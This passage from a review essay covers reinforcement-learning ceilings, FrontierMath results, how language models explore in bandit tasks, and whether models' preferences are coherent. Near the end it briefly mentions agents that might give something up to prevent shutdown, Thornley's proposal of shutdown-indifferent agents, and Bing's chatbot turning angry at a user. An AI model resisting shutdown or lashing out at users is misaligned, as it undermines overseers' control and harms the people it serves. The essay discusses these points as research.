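A fitted ceiling may have little to do with the task, as the result for numerical precision shows. One program generated the answers and another updated the model, and rounding made them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Using more precise numbers raised the fitted ceiling by nine percentage points. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so an ideally rational agent would score 1.0 on a correctly marked set. As in chess, the gap between the ceiling and a perfect score must come from limited computation or training.

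These effects also depend on one another. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in their finished method, the ceiling barely changed, and even numerical precision made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model. Ceilings varied by about 0.02 between repeated runs, so small differences mean little. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), a review, adopts the distinction between the ceiling and the speed of approach. It lists the update rule and numerical precision among the choices that mainly affect speed, although both raised the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' first experiments.

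A more basic dispute is whether anyone can measure the ceiling before a model gets close to it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, argue that short runs can't identify it reliably. They use a simpler law in which each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount to the score. The score can't keep rising this way, because it can't exceed 100%, but over a limited range the law is hard to distinguish from an S-curve. For example, on an S-curve with B = 1, a model has made 33%, 50% and 67% of its eventual gain at half, one and two times C_mid, so each doubling adds about 17 percentage points. If the next doubling added the same amount, the model would reach 83% at four times C_mid, where the S-curve gives 80%. The difference becomes large only at eight times C_mid, where the simpler law gives 100% and the S-curve gives 89%.

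*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared both laws on real training runs and found that each explained more than 99% of the variation on average. Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the computation used for fitting, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. Khatri and colleagues' long runs are therefore good evidence for the curve they tested, but a ceiling fitted to a run that is still climbing steadily is much less certain.

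Shen and colleagues also found that the results of reinforcement learning depend on pretraining. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then trained them on chess puzzles with a reward for the full correct solution. A model's loss on human games predicted its puzzle score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. A ceiling estimated for one pretrained model therefore doesn't apply to its successor.

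Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. One way to test this is to measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Training that raised a model's success rate on a puzzle from 5% to 50% would improve single-attempt success tenfold, but it would raise pass@16 only from 56% to nearly 100%. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, single-attempt success rose steadily while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models, which fits the view that training mostly reinforces what a model can already do. On the hardest puzzles, however, training also led the model to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen before, along with some wrong ones.

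### Why the loss floor doesn't limit ability

Average loss gives every token the same weight, but some tokens matter far more than others. Suppose a model has to write a 1,000-token proof in which one token commits it to the right idea, and the model can write the rest reliably. If training raises the probability of that token from 1% to 90%, the chance of a correct proof rises by the same amount, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045 nats, about 0.2% of Chinchilla's predicted loss.

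This effect is milder in real models. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, was trained with about as much computation as Chinchilla but on only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.967 for Gopher and 1.921 for Chinchilla, a difference of 2.4%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

Kaplan and colleagues suggested measuring a model's distance from the floor instead of its total loss. Adding random tokens to every test passage would raise every model's loss by the same amount without making any model less capable. Differences between models would shrink as a share of the total loss, but each model's distance from the floor would stay the same. However, this measure needs an accurate value of E.

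Even a model that reached the floor, E, would only be a perfect predictor of what people write. Trained on human chess games, it would predict blunders as often as people make them. If it chose its moves from those predictions, it would play about as well as the people in its data. Rewarding correct moves changes the goal from predicting people to solving the position, and E does not determine the best possible score on that new goal.

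An agent can also do things that its language model can't do in a single prediction. A model that hasn't memorized the 87,653rd digit of π can do little better than guess, with a 10% chance of being right. If it can run a program, it can calculate the digit. The program doesn't change the model's ability to predict ordinary text, but it gives the agent more computation for this question. A web search can add evidence, and written reasoning gives the model more steps before it commits to an answer.

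### FrontierMath and the ceiling of a test

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI (2026), *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in one run with web search and code execution, and 17% when problems solved in either of two runs are counted. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. Vellum, a software company, reproduces the more exact figures from OpenAI's table.

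| System | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| Best system in July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

Epoch AI corrected the set in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and kept 43 problems in Tier 4. The top and bottom halves of the table are therefore not strictly comparable. Errors in the answer keys also lower the highest score that a correct solver can get. If 10% of the keys were wrong, a perfect mathematician would score 90%, and improving systems would level off there because of the wrong keys.

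OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, but the results for GPT-5.4 Pro don't suggest that this gave it an unfair advantage. It solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the others, although the difference was not statistically significant.

In July 2025, an ideally rational agent would have solved every correctly stated problem, as it would have in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. Actual systems fell 95 points short because their computation and training were limited, and they closed nearly all of that gap in 14 months. The low early scores were therefore not evidence of a low ceiling.

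GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, about one problem short of perfect, so the test has almost no room left to measure further progress. Harder problems can still distinguish between systems. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI system produced in 2026, many of them written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof.

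## Exploration, where the best strategy can be calculated

A FrontierMath problem contains all the information a solver needs, but in many other tasks an agent first has to gather information, which takes time or other resources. The simplest model of such tasks is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The agent faces several options with unknown payoffs, picks one on each trial, and sees only that option's payoff. It has to divide its trials between exploring (trying an option to learn about it) and exploiting (picking the option that looks best so far).

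### Why an ideal agent still loses something

Suppose an agent knows that one machine pays $1 on 55% of trials. It knows nothing about a second machine, so it treats every payoff rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If it has only one trial, it should use the first machine, because it expects the second to pay only 50% of the time.

With two trials, using the first machine twice earns $1.10 on average. The agent could instead start with the second machine. If it pays, Bayes' rule raises its expected payoff rate to 2/3, and the agent stays. If it doesn't, the expected rate falls to 1/3, and the agent switches. This plan earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55, or about $1.11 on average, so the ideally rational agent explores. AIXI explores for the same reason. But if the second machine turns out to be bad, the agent has wasted a trial that someone who knew the payoff rates would have used on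 the first machine.

Regret measures this loss. It is the expected reward an agent gives up compared with always picking the best option. For two options that pay one unit on 60% and 50% of trials, independently of each other, 10,000 trials give:

| Agent | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Knows every outcome in advance | 8,000 |
| Knows both payoff rates | 6,000 |
| Learns the rates efficiently | roughly 5,955 |
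| Picks at random | 5,500 |
| Always picks the worse option | 5,000 |

Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the second row, which is less demanding than the clairvoyant benchmark but still out of reach for an agent that has to learn the rates.

### The Lai–Robbins bound

The third row comes from a theorem that Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985, which *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) explains. For a better option with payoff rate p and a worse one with rate q, regret over a large number of trials T is at least about

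(p − q) / KL(q, p) × ln T

where KL(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). This is the KL divergence again, here measuring how easily an observer can tell the two rates apart. For rates of 0.6 and 0.5 it is 0.0204. The agent must therefore try the worse option about 9.21 / 0.0204 = 451 times in 10,000 trials, losing 0.1 units each time, for a regret of about 45. An agent stuck on the worse option loses 1,000.

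The logarithm arises because the agent has to rule out bad luck. If the option that looks worse actually paid slightly more than 60%, the chance that n trials would make it look like a 50% option is roughly e^(−n × KL). Abandoning it by mistake could add regret proportional to T, so the agent has to keep testing it until that chance falls to about 1/T, which takes ln T / KL trials. Making T ten times larger adds only about 11 units of regret.

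The theorem covers only strategies that do well whatever the payoff rates are. It doesn't cover an agent that always picks the first option, which has no regret when that option is the better one. The formula is a guide only for long runs. For rates of 0.51 and 0.50, it gives a regret of 460 units over 10,000 trials, but an agent that always picked the worse option would lose only 100.

Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, prove that a simple program reaches the bound in the long run when each trial either pays or doesn't. It refines an older method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", which picks the option with the highest value of

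average payoff + C × √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of trials so far, n is how often the agent has tried that option, and C is a constant. With C = 0.5, an option that averaged 0.6 over 100 trials gets a value of 0.71, and one that averaged 0.5 over 10 trials gets 0.84. UCB therefore tries the second one again. This takes a few arithmetic operations per option, so lack of computation can't explain why a large language model would do worse.

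### How language models explore

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a repeated choice between five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. Over 100 trials, an agent stuck on a worse button earns on average only 20 fewer rewards than one that always picks the best button. A good algorithm also loses many rewards while it learns, so total reward barely distinguishes the two. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted the runs in which the model never returned to the best button after a certain point. With a basic prompt and 500 trials, this happened to GPT-4 in more than 60% of runs. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, written reasoning, and a ready-made summary of each button's average reward. Without the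 summary, GPT-4 failed even with the hint and written reasoning.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of poor exploration in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The most common failure was greediness, or settling on the best of the few options tried so far. With ten buttons and 50 trials, the smallest model tried four buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. If the best button is equally likely to be any of the ten, the larger models would never try it in about a third of runs. When the models didn't write out their reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

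The smallest model also copied past choices, picking a button that appeared many times in the history 96% of the time, however low its rewards had been. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but it was still greedy.

The third failure was not acting on a correct calculation. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out the UCB method, calculate the values and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of cases. Even then, it picked the best button it had already tried 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction) and the one it had identified as right only 21% of the time.

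The largest model's regret fell almost to UCB's level when a program made it try every button once at the start. The model could use information well but didn't collect enough of it. Trying every button first isn't always best, though. With 20 buttons and 50 trials, the two larger models had lower regret than UCB, which uses its first 20 trials to try each button once.

### What training changes

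Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models on bandits by reinforcement learning. Regret fell for both, and the share of buttons the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points, though it still explored too little. An extra reward for each new button raised that share from 50% to 70%. Training the model to imitate records of UCB's choices brought its regret close to UCB's.

*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. After training on 50-trial bandit problems, the models had about as little regret as UCB, and the skill carried over to runs six times as long and to other types of payoff. But they had become greedier and more likely to abandon the best option early. Some models trained to imitate UCB beat it on average by giving up sooner on options that started badly.

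A low average regret can hide such failures. Suppose an agent choosing between the options that pay 60% and 50% of the time loses 20 units in 98% of runs but gets stuck on the worse option in the other 2%. Over 10,000 trials, its average regret is about 40, slightly less than the Lai–Robbins figure. Over 100,000 trials, its average regret is about 220, while the Lai–Robbins figure is only 56. Training on short runs therefore rewards behavior that leads to large losses in long ones.

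### Tests on newer models

Newer models still commit too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language models chose which of two other agents to delegate work to in each of 50 rounds. They usually settled on one agent within the first few rounds and kept choosing it to the end, and in many runs it was the worse of the two.

Written reasoning helps mainly with interpreting evidence, rather than gathering it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated the two skills using a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased one. A single red result raises the probability that a button is biased from 25% to 37.5%, and a single green result lowers it to about 6%. The best strategy is to keep pressing the available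 button that is most likely to be biased, which leads to the right answer in 67.8% of games. People and the best language model, GPT-5 mini, both answered correctly in about 61% of games.

Across eight models, longer reasoning reduced the loss from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the loss from pressing the wrong buttons by only 3.0 points. Every model was worse than people at choosing which evidence to gather. Button presses earn no reward in this game, so it isn't a standard bandit problem, but that makes the weakness in gathering evidence easier to isolate.

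Neither model size nor reasoning helped consistently in *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). In its tasks, mediocre solutions are easy to find and good ones are hard to find. The model has to find a tall, narrow peak among lower ones, a tree branch that starts badly but improves, or settings that satisfy a hidden list of conditions. The table gives the best result found in 36 queries, as a share of the maximum.

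| | Peaks | Tree | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning mode | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Simple program written for the task | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

JafariRaviz and colleagues also split the same number of queries among several separate attempts and kept the best result. They proved that splitting can't help an optimal searcher on these tasks, yet it improved the models' results.

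An agent can also explore too little by checking the same options too often. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) simulated a laboratory that searches 160,000 protein-like candidates with 60 noisy measurements and then nominates one. They ran the models with reasoning off or minimal. The best candidate in their artificial test set has a value of 8.76.

| | Measurements spent on re-testing | Value of the nominated candidate |
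|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Simple fixed rule | 24% | 7.87 |

The first three models re-tested so much partly because they ran short of new candidates worth trying, and giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little and often nominated a candidate it had measured only once. The differences in the last column are small, and Karim and Keon chose the rule's amount of re-testing after seeing which setting worked best. The differences were much larger on real data for the protein GB1, where GPT-6.1 Sol reached 6.36, about level with the rule's 6.09, and DeepSeek V3.1 reached only 0.84.

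An agent that can run programs could let UCB choose for it, but in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), agents given UCB and a similar method performed worse than those tools did alone. Reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning, but how strongly they intended to explore did not correspond to how much they learned from the experiments they chose.

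Expectations from training text can also mislead language models. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave models three options with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each once was enough to identify the best. With meaningless labels, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had about as little regret as UCB. In a farming version, the worst field was called "Productive Grassland" and the best "Arid Desert", and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 had 97% of the maximum possible regret. The misleading labels didn't affect Gemini in that version, but they did in one about recommending clothes. OLMo and Qwen were limited to 150 tokens of reasoning, which may have made the problem worse.

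It is reasonable to start with the grassland, since names usually carry information, but it is a mistake never to check the alternatives. AIXI behaves similarly under a dogmatic prior. The models explored much more when Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every payoff, although this leaves the differences between the options unchanged. Apparently the models treated a reward of 25 as good enough to stop searching, but not a reward of −75.

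### Small networks that come close to the optimum

Much smaller networks can explore almost perfectly if they train on the right bandits. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) used networks with a memory and 256 units per layer. For each game, they cleared the network's memory, drew new payoff rates for two options at random, and let it play 20 trials. Over many games, training adjusted the network to earn more reward.

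The average reward over these games estimates expected utility, with the distribution of payoff rates as the prior. A network that earns the highest possible average is therefore Bayes-optimal, meaning it acts as an ideally rational agent with that prior would, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

Mikulik and colleagues could check the result because John Gittins had found a way to calculate the optimal strategy. His method gives each option an index, the guaranteed payoff per trial that would be as attractive as the chance to try that option. The agent then picks the option with the highest index. In the earlier two-trial example, the unknown machine has an index of about 0.556, slightly higher than the known machine's 0.55. The trained networks earned almost exactly as much as this strategy, and all ten training runs converged on it.

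This success depends on the training games. Suppose an agent has trained only on pairs of machines where one pays 90% of the time and the other 10%. Its best strategy is to count each win as evidence for the machine it used and each loss as evidence for the other, and to use whichever has more evidence. On such pairs it loses only about 0.6 units in total, however long it plays. The Lai–Robbins bound doesn't apply, because this strategy does badly on other pairs. On machines that pay 80% and 60% of the time, it has a 23% chance of settling permanently on the worse one. That machine pays more often than not, so the agent grows more certain that it is the 90% machine.

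*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew what the uncertainty was. *VariBAD* (2019), which trains agents for more complex tasks in a similar way, predicts that when the test tasks differ from the training tasks, the agent will draw the wrong conclusions from its observations, and that even if it reached the right ones, it wouldn't know how to act on beliefs that never arose in training. Small differences may do little harm, and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) found that a trained network's skill carried over to related bandits to some extent. Training on more varied games also helps, but an agent prepared for every pair of payoff rates can't rely on a few early wins, so it needs more trials to find the better machine even when one pays 90% and the other 10%.

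## Whether larger models make more consistent choices

In a bandit problem, the payoffs determine which choice is best, but many other choices, such as whether to take a kayak or a horse, have no correct answer because they depend on what the agent values. Researchers can still measure preference coherence, the degree to which an agent's choices fit one consistent ranking or utility function. An ideally rational agent's choices would fit perfectly, so an inconsistency is a shortfall even when nobody knows what the agent ought to want.

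### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed language models two events at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the events. The 500 events form 124,750 pairs, so a program picked the most informative ones.

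A model "prefers" an event here if it picks that event more often than the other. To turn these frequencies into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each event varies randomly around a mean μ with standard deviation σ. The probability of picking x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model picks the better event 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 0.25, it does so 99.8% of the time. When utilities fitted to some of the answers also predict the rest, the choices are close to a single ranking. These predictions became steadily more accurate from weaker to stronger models.

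Mazeika and colleagues mention 18 open models in their main text but list 28 in the appendix, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The five proprietary models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. The paper describes the trends it reports as effects of scale, but it mostly orders the models by their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Better training also raises that score, as when Chinchilla outscored Gopher with a quarter of its parameters.

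### What a cycle rate below 1% means

Three events form a cycle if a model picks the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. The three answers have eight possible combinations, two of which are cycles, so random answers would produce cycles 25% of the time. The largest models produced them less than 1% of the time.

Suppose a model has a fixed ranking and picks the higher-ranked event with probability p in every pair. Its chance of producing a cycle among three events is p(1 − p), which is 25% when p is 0.5, 9% when p is 0.9 and about 1% when p is 0.99. A model that always answered each question the same way, but chose those answers arbitrarily, would still produce cycles in a quarter of cases, so firm answers alone aren't enough to avoid them. The largest models therefore have something close to a ranking.

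A model can be consistent without ranking events sensibly. For example, a model that always picked the event with the longer description would never produce a cycle. But GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar across seven languages, different wordings and different labels for the options, which suggests that they depend on the meaning of the text. A linear formula applied to a model's internal activity while it read a single event also predicted that event's utility more accurately in larger models.

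### Lotteries, open questions and delays

Besides a ranking of outcomes, expected utility theory requires the utility of a lottery to equal the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The difference between a lottery's utility and the weighted average shrank as models' MMLU scores rose. The same trend appeared when models had to supply the probabilities themselves, for example when they compared a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election with victories by individual candidates.

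The utilities predicted models' answers to open questions less reliably. On questions such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest in forced choices a little more than 60% of the time.

One trend in the paper conflicts with coherence. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different amount after 1 to 60 months. Larger models' choices came closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a payment after t months is divided by 1 + kt. With k = 0.2, $1,000 now beats $1,150 in a month, which is worth $958. But $1,150 in 13 months (worth $319) beats $1,000 in 12 months (worth $294). An agent that applied this formula afresh each month would plan to wait for the larger payment and then change its mind a year later. Exponential discounting, which divides by the same factor for every month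 of delay, never causes such reversals, but it fitted larger models less well.

### Choosing by position

Even strong models sometimes answer with the same letter when the order of the two events is swapped. When they had no clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to pick A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie. They averaged the answers from both orders, which turns such cases into a 50–50 split, and found that the fitted utilities then predicted choices better.

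Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between two identical investment portfolios by answering with a single letter and no written reasoning. They scored each model from 0, if it always picked the same label, to 1, if it picked both equally often. Nine models scored below 0.1. Position therefore decides the answer when the options are otherwise identical, as Mazeika and colleagues' interpretation predicts.

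The same models did much better when the portfolios differed. After averaging out the effect of position, all 12 always ranked a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk above the other. Their transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for four of the models.

The models were less consistent when offered a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two. Adding it should not have affected the choice between those two, a condition economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. (This condition concerns the menu of options, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence, which concerns lotteries.) Scores ranged from 0.920 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which means the odds between the two better portfolios shifted by about 17%, down to 0.122 for Gemma 4, which means they shifted about 15-fold. Such a shift changes which portfolio is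 the favourite only when the two are close enough in value.

The larger model scored lower in both same-family pairs, with 0.763 against 0.920 for Llama 3.1 and 0.322 against 0.644 for Qwen3. This is weak evidence that size makes the problem worse, partly because the larger models also reacted more strongly to any difference between portfolios, and the score penalizes large shifts in the odds whatever their cause.

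Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, apply a stricter standard to position bias. They also asked questions in both orders, but counted a changed answer as a violation of Completeness. Their models could answer "Indifferent", so being forced to choose doesn't explain the changed answers. An agent could remove the bias by asking itself each question in both orders, which would only double the computation, so this shortfall comes mainly from training and design.

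### Changing an option by degrees

If someone prefers A to B, they should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models do this, using events from Mazeika and colleagues' collection. They wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each event by changing the intensity of one property. A set about press freedom might run from a government that jails journalists to one that protects them by law. They left out events that could vary only in quantity. Another model, GPT-5.5, checked the order of the versions in several ways, and 100 of 146 sets passed.

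Ajayi and colleagues then compared all seven versions in each set with 30 unrelated statements, asking each question 10 times in each order. This gave 3,000 series of seven win rates for each model. A series passed if the win rate never fell from one version to the next better one. A fall means the model's choices form a cycle, because it picks the better version over the worse one and the worse one over the unrelated statement, but picks the better one over that statement less often than it picks the worse one.

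On average, only 59.5% of series passed. But when models directly compared two versions from the same set, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, so they could usually recognize the order.

| Model | Series passed, no reasoning | Series passed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
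| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Model size didn't predict consistency. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model was the most consistent of the three, with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters passed 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make them more consistent, but they didn't test this.

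Written reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models much more consistent, and the smallest with reasoning beat the largest without it. It helped Opus and Nemotron only slightly, and GLM became less consistent. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, which counts a series as a pass if its win rate never changes, so a model can do well by ignoring the differences between versions. With reasoning, the share of series with a statistically reliable upward trend fell from 86% to 77% for GPT-5.4 Nano, from 82% to 70% for Mini and from 77% to 66% for the full model. Ignoring the differences is sometimes right, for instance if even the best version is far less important than the other statement.

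Tak and colleagues also found that models that reasoned first violated the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms less often, across several families and sizes. To test Continuity, they offered a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that pays either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. A consistent model switches from the $20 to the gamble once and never switches back. But in this test and the one for Independence, they told the models to maximize their money, so success shows that a model can pursue a goal it has been given, not that it has stable preferences of its own.

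A model's answer doesn't always follow from its reasoning, either. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3 whether it preferred $20 or $30, it reasoned that an AI can't receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then answered $30.

### How both results can hold

Similar models can have a cycle rate below 1% in Mazeika and colleagues' test and a pass rate below 60% in Ajayi and colleagues' test. The cycle test involves three answers, usually about very different events. Each series in Ajayi and colleagues' test has six steps between similar versions, and a fall at any step fails the whole series. If each step had an independent 8% chance of a fall, about 61% of series would pass.

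Random variation explains some of these falls, but probably not most. Ajayi and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer each time, which limits variation between repeats. The failures were also concentrated in certain subjects. With reasoning, models passed 89% of series about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. More likely, an event's utility depends partly on what the model is comparing it with. Buchanan and Foster's third portfolio had a similar effect. Such shifts are usually too small to matter when one option is much better than the other, so a single utility function can predict most choices and still fail on close ones.

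The two studies also compare different sets of models. Mazeika and colleagues cover several families, from small, weak models to much stronger ones. The three GPT-5.4 models are all fairly capable, and they may differ in training as well as size. Consistency could improve a lot over the wider range but stop improving with size among the most capable models.

### Exploiting inconsistent choices

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes tests from economics that detect inconsistent choices and measure how much someone could gain by exploiting them. Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves of bread cost $2, and a shopper with $10 buys two apples and four loaves. The next day, apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, and the shopper buys four apples and two loaves. Each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $8. If the shopper always wants more food, no utility function can explain both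 purchases.

If the prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each basket when it costs $8 and sell it to the shopper when it costs $10, earning $4 on every $20 of sales. A standard consistency index is 1 for a consistent shopper but 0.8 here, because the contradiction disappears only if we treat at least 20% of the budget as waste.

Andrews reports that Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), gave GPT-3.5 budget problems of this kind about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's in comparable experiments. However, each problem had only two goods and there were few budgets, so the model had few chances to contradict itself. Andrews also cites Wen (2025), who found that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices substantially less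 consistent.

Chadwick and colleagues (2025) exploited models' inconsistencies by building Dutch books from their probability estimates and money pumps from their intransitive preferences. High average scores therefore don't protect a model from an opponent that searches for its inconsistencies, much as KataGo's high rating didn't protect it from a program trained to beat it.

Developers could train against these weaknesses. Andrews proposes generating artificial choice problems, calculating an index from the model's answers, and penalizing the model for any inconsistency. This would not require humans to judge which answers are right. Training can change a model's preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to adopt two different attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched both targets.

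### Must capable agents maximize expected utility?

According to a well-known argument, capable agents will end up maximizing expected utility because any other agent can be led to give something up for nothing. A capable agent would notice such losses and stop making the choices that cause them. Mazeika and colleagues' results look like an early sign of this shift.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't show that agents who break the axioms lose anything. Showing that requires money-pump arguments, which Thornley thinks fail against agents that violate only Completeness.

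Suppose an agent prefers a teaching job at $50,000 to the same job at $49,000, but can't rank either against a nursing job. It isn't indifferent between teaching and nursing, because a $1,000 raise would then decide the choice. If the agent accepts any swap between jobs it can't rank, it might exchange the $50,000 job for nursing and then nursing for the $49,000 job, which leaves it worse off. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule refuses the second swap, so it avoids the loss without having to rank teaching against nursing.

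One reply is that the agent's past shouldn't matter. Gustafsson's money pumps rely on the principle that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. If so, an agent that now has the nursing job should respond to the $49,000 offer in the same way whether or not it once turned down $50,000. Thornley's rule violates this principle, but doing so doesn't leave the agent worse off in this example, so anyone who makes this reply needs another reason to accept the principle.

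John Wentworth and David Lorell give a different reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a change. Suppose there are two members, and one of two equally likely opportunities will arise. The first would give one member 10 units of utility and take 1 from the other, and the second would do the reverse. If the members wait to see which one arises, the member who would lose vetoes it and both get nothing. If they agree in advance to accept either, each expects to gain 4.5 units. An agent that can make binding plans therefore has a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences.

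This is a stronger reply, because the loss is real and the argument doesn't require the past to be irrelevant. But it applies only when the agent can commit itself and expects opportunities that balance out, so it gives some agents a reason to make their preferences more complete without proving that every capable agent will. Developers might also prefer to keep some gaps in an agent's preferences. Thornley has proposed building agents with no preference between being shut down earlier or later, so that they wouldn't give anything up to prevent shutdown.

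The claim that capable agents maximize utility also needs a limit on what can have utility. The academic who lost $60 by switching between job offers until she was back at the first would be maximizing utility if she enjoyed swapping contracts. Without such a limit, every pattern of behaviour maximizes something, so we could predict nothing from the claim. Ajayi and colleagues raise a related objection to fitted utility functions, so they test whether preferences carry over to new versions of the same event.

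### Does imitation limit rationality?

The essay *We Shouldn’t Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* argues that language models are rational only by imitation. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, including the blunders in records of chess games. The model reasons well when it imitates people who reason well, but it can start imitating something else, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot became angry with a user. The essay concludes that rationality acquired this way is brittle, and that an advanced AI could be very competent at pursuing a goal it adopted for no good reason.

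Tak and colleagues' experiments with emotion provide some support for the idea that a model can be fairly consistent while it imitates one character, yet have quite different preferences when it imitates another. Models told to act mildly afraid never chose to gamble, even when the gamble was worth more on average, but their answers satisfied the axioms only slightly less often than without that instruction.

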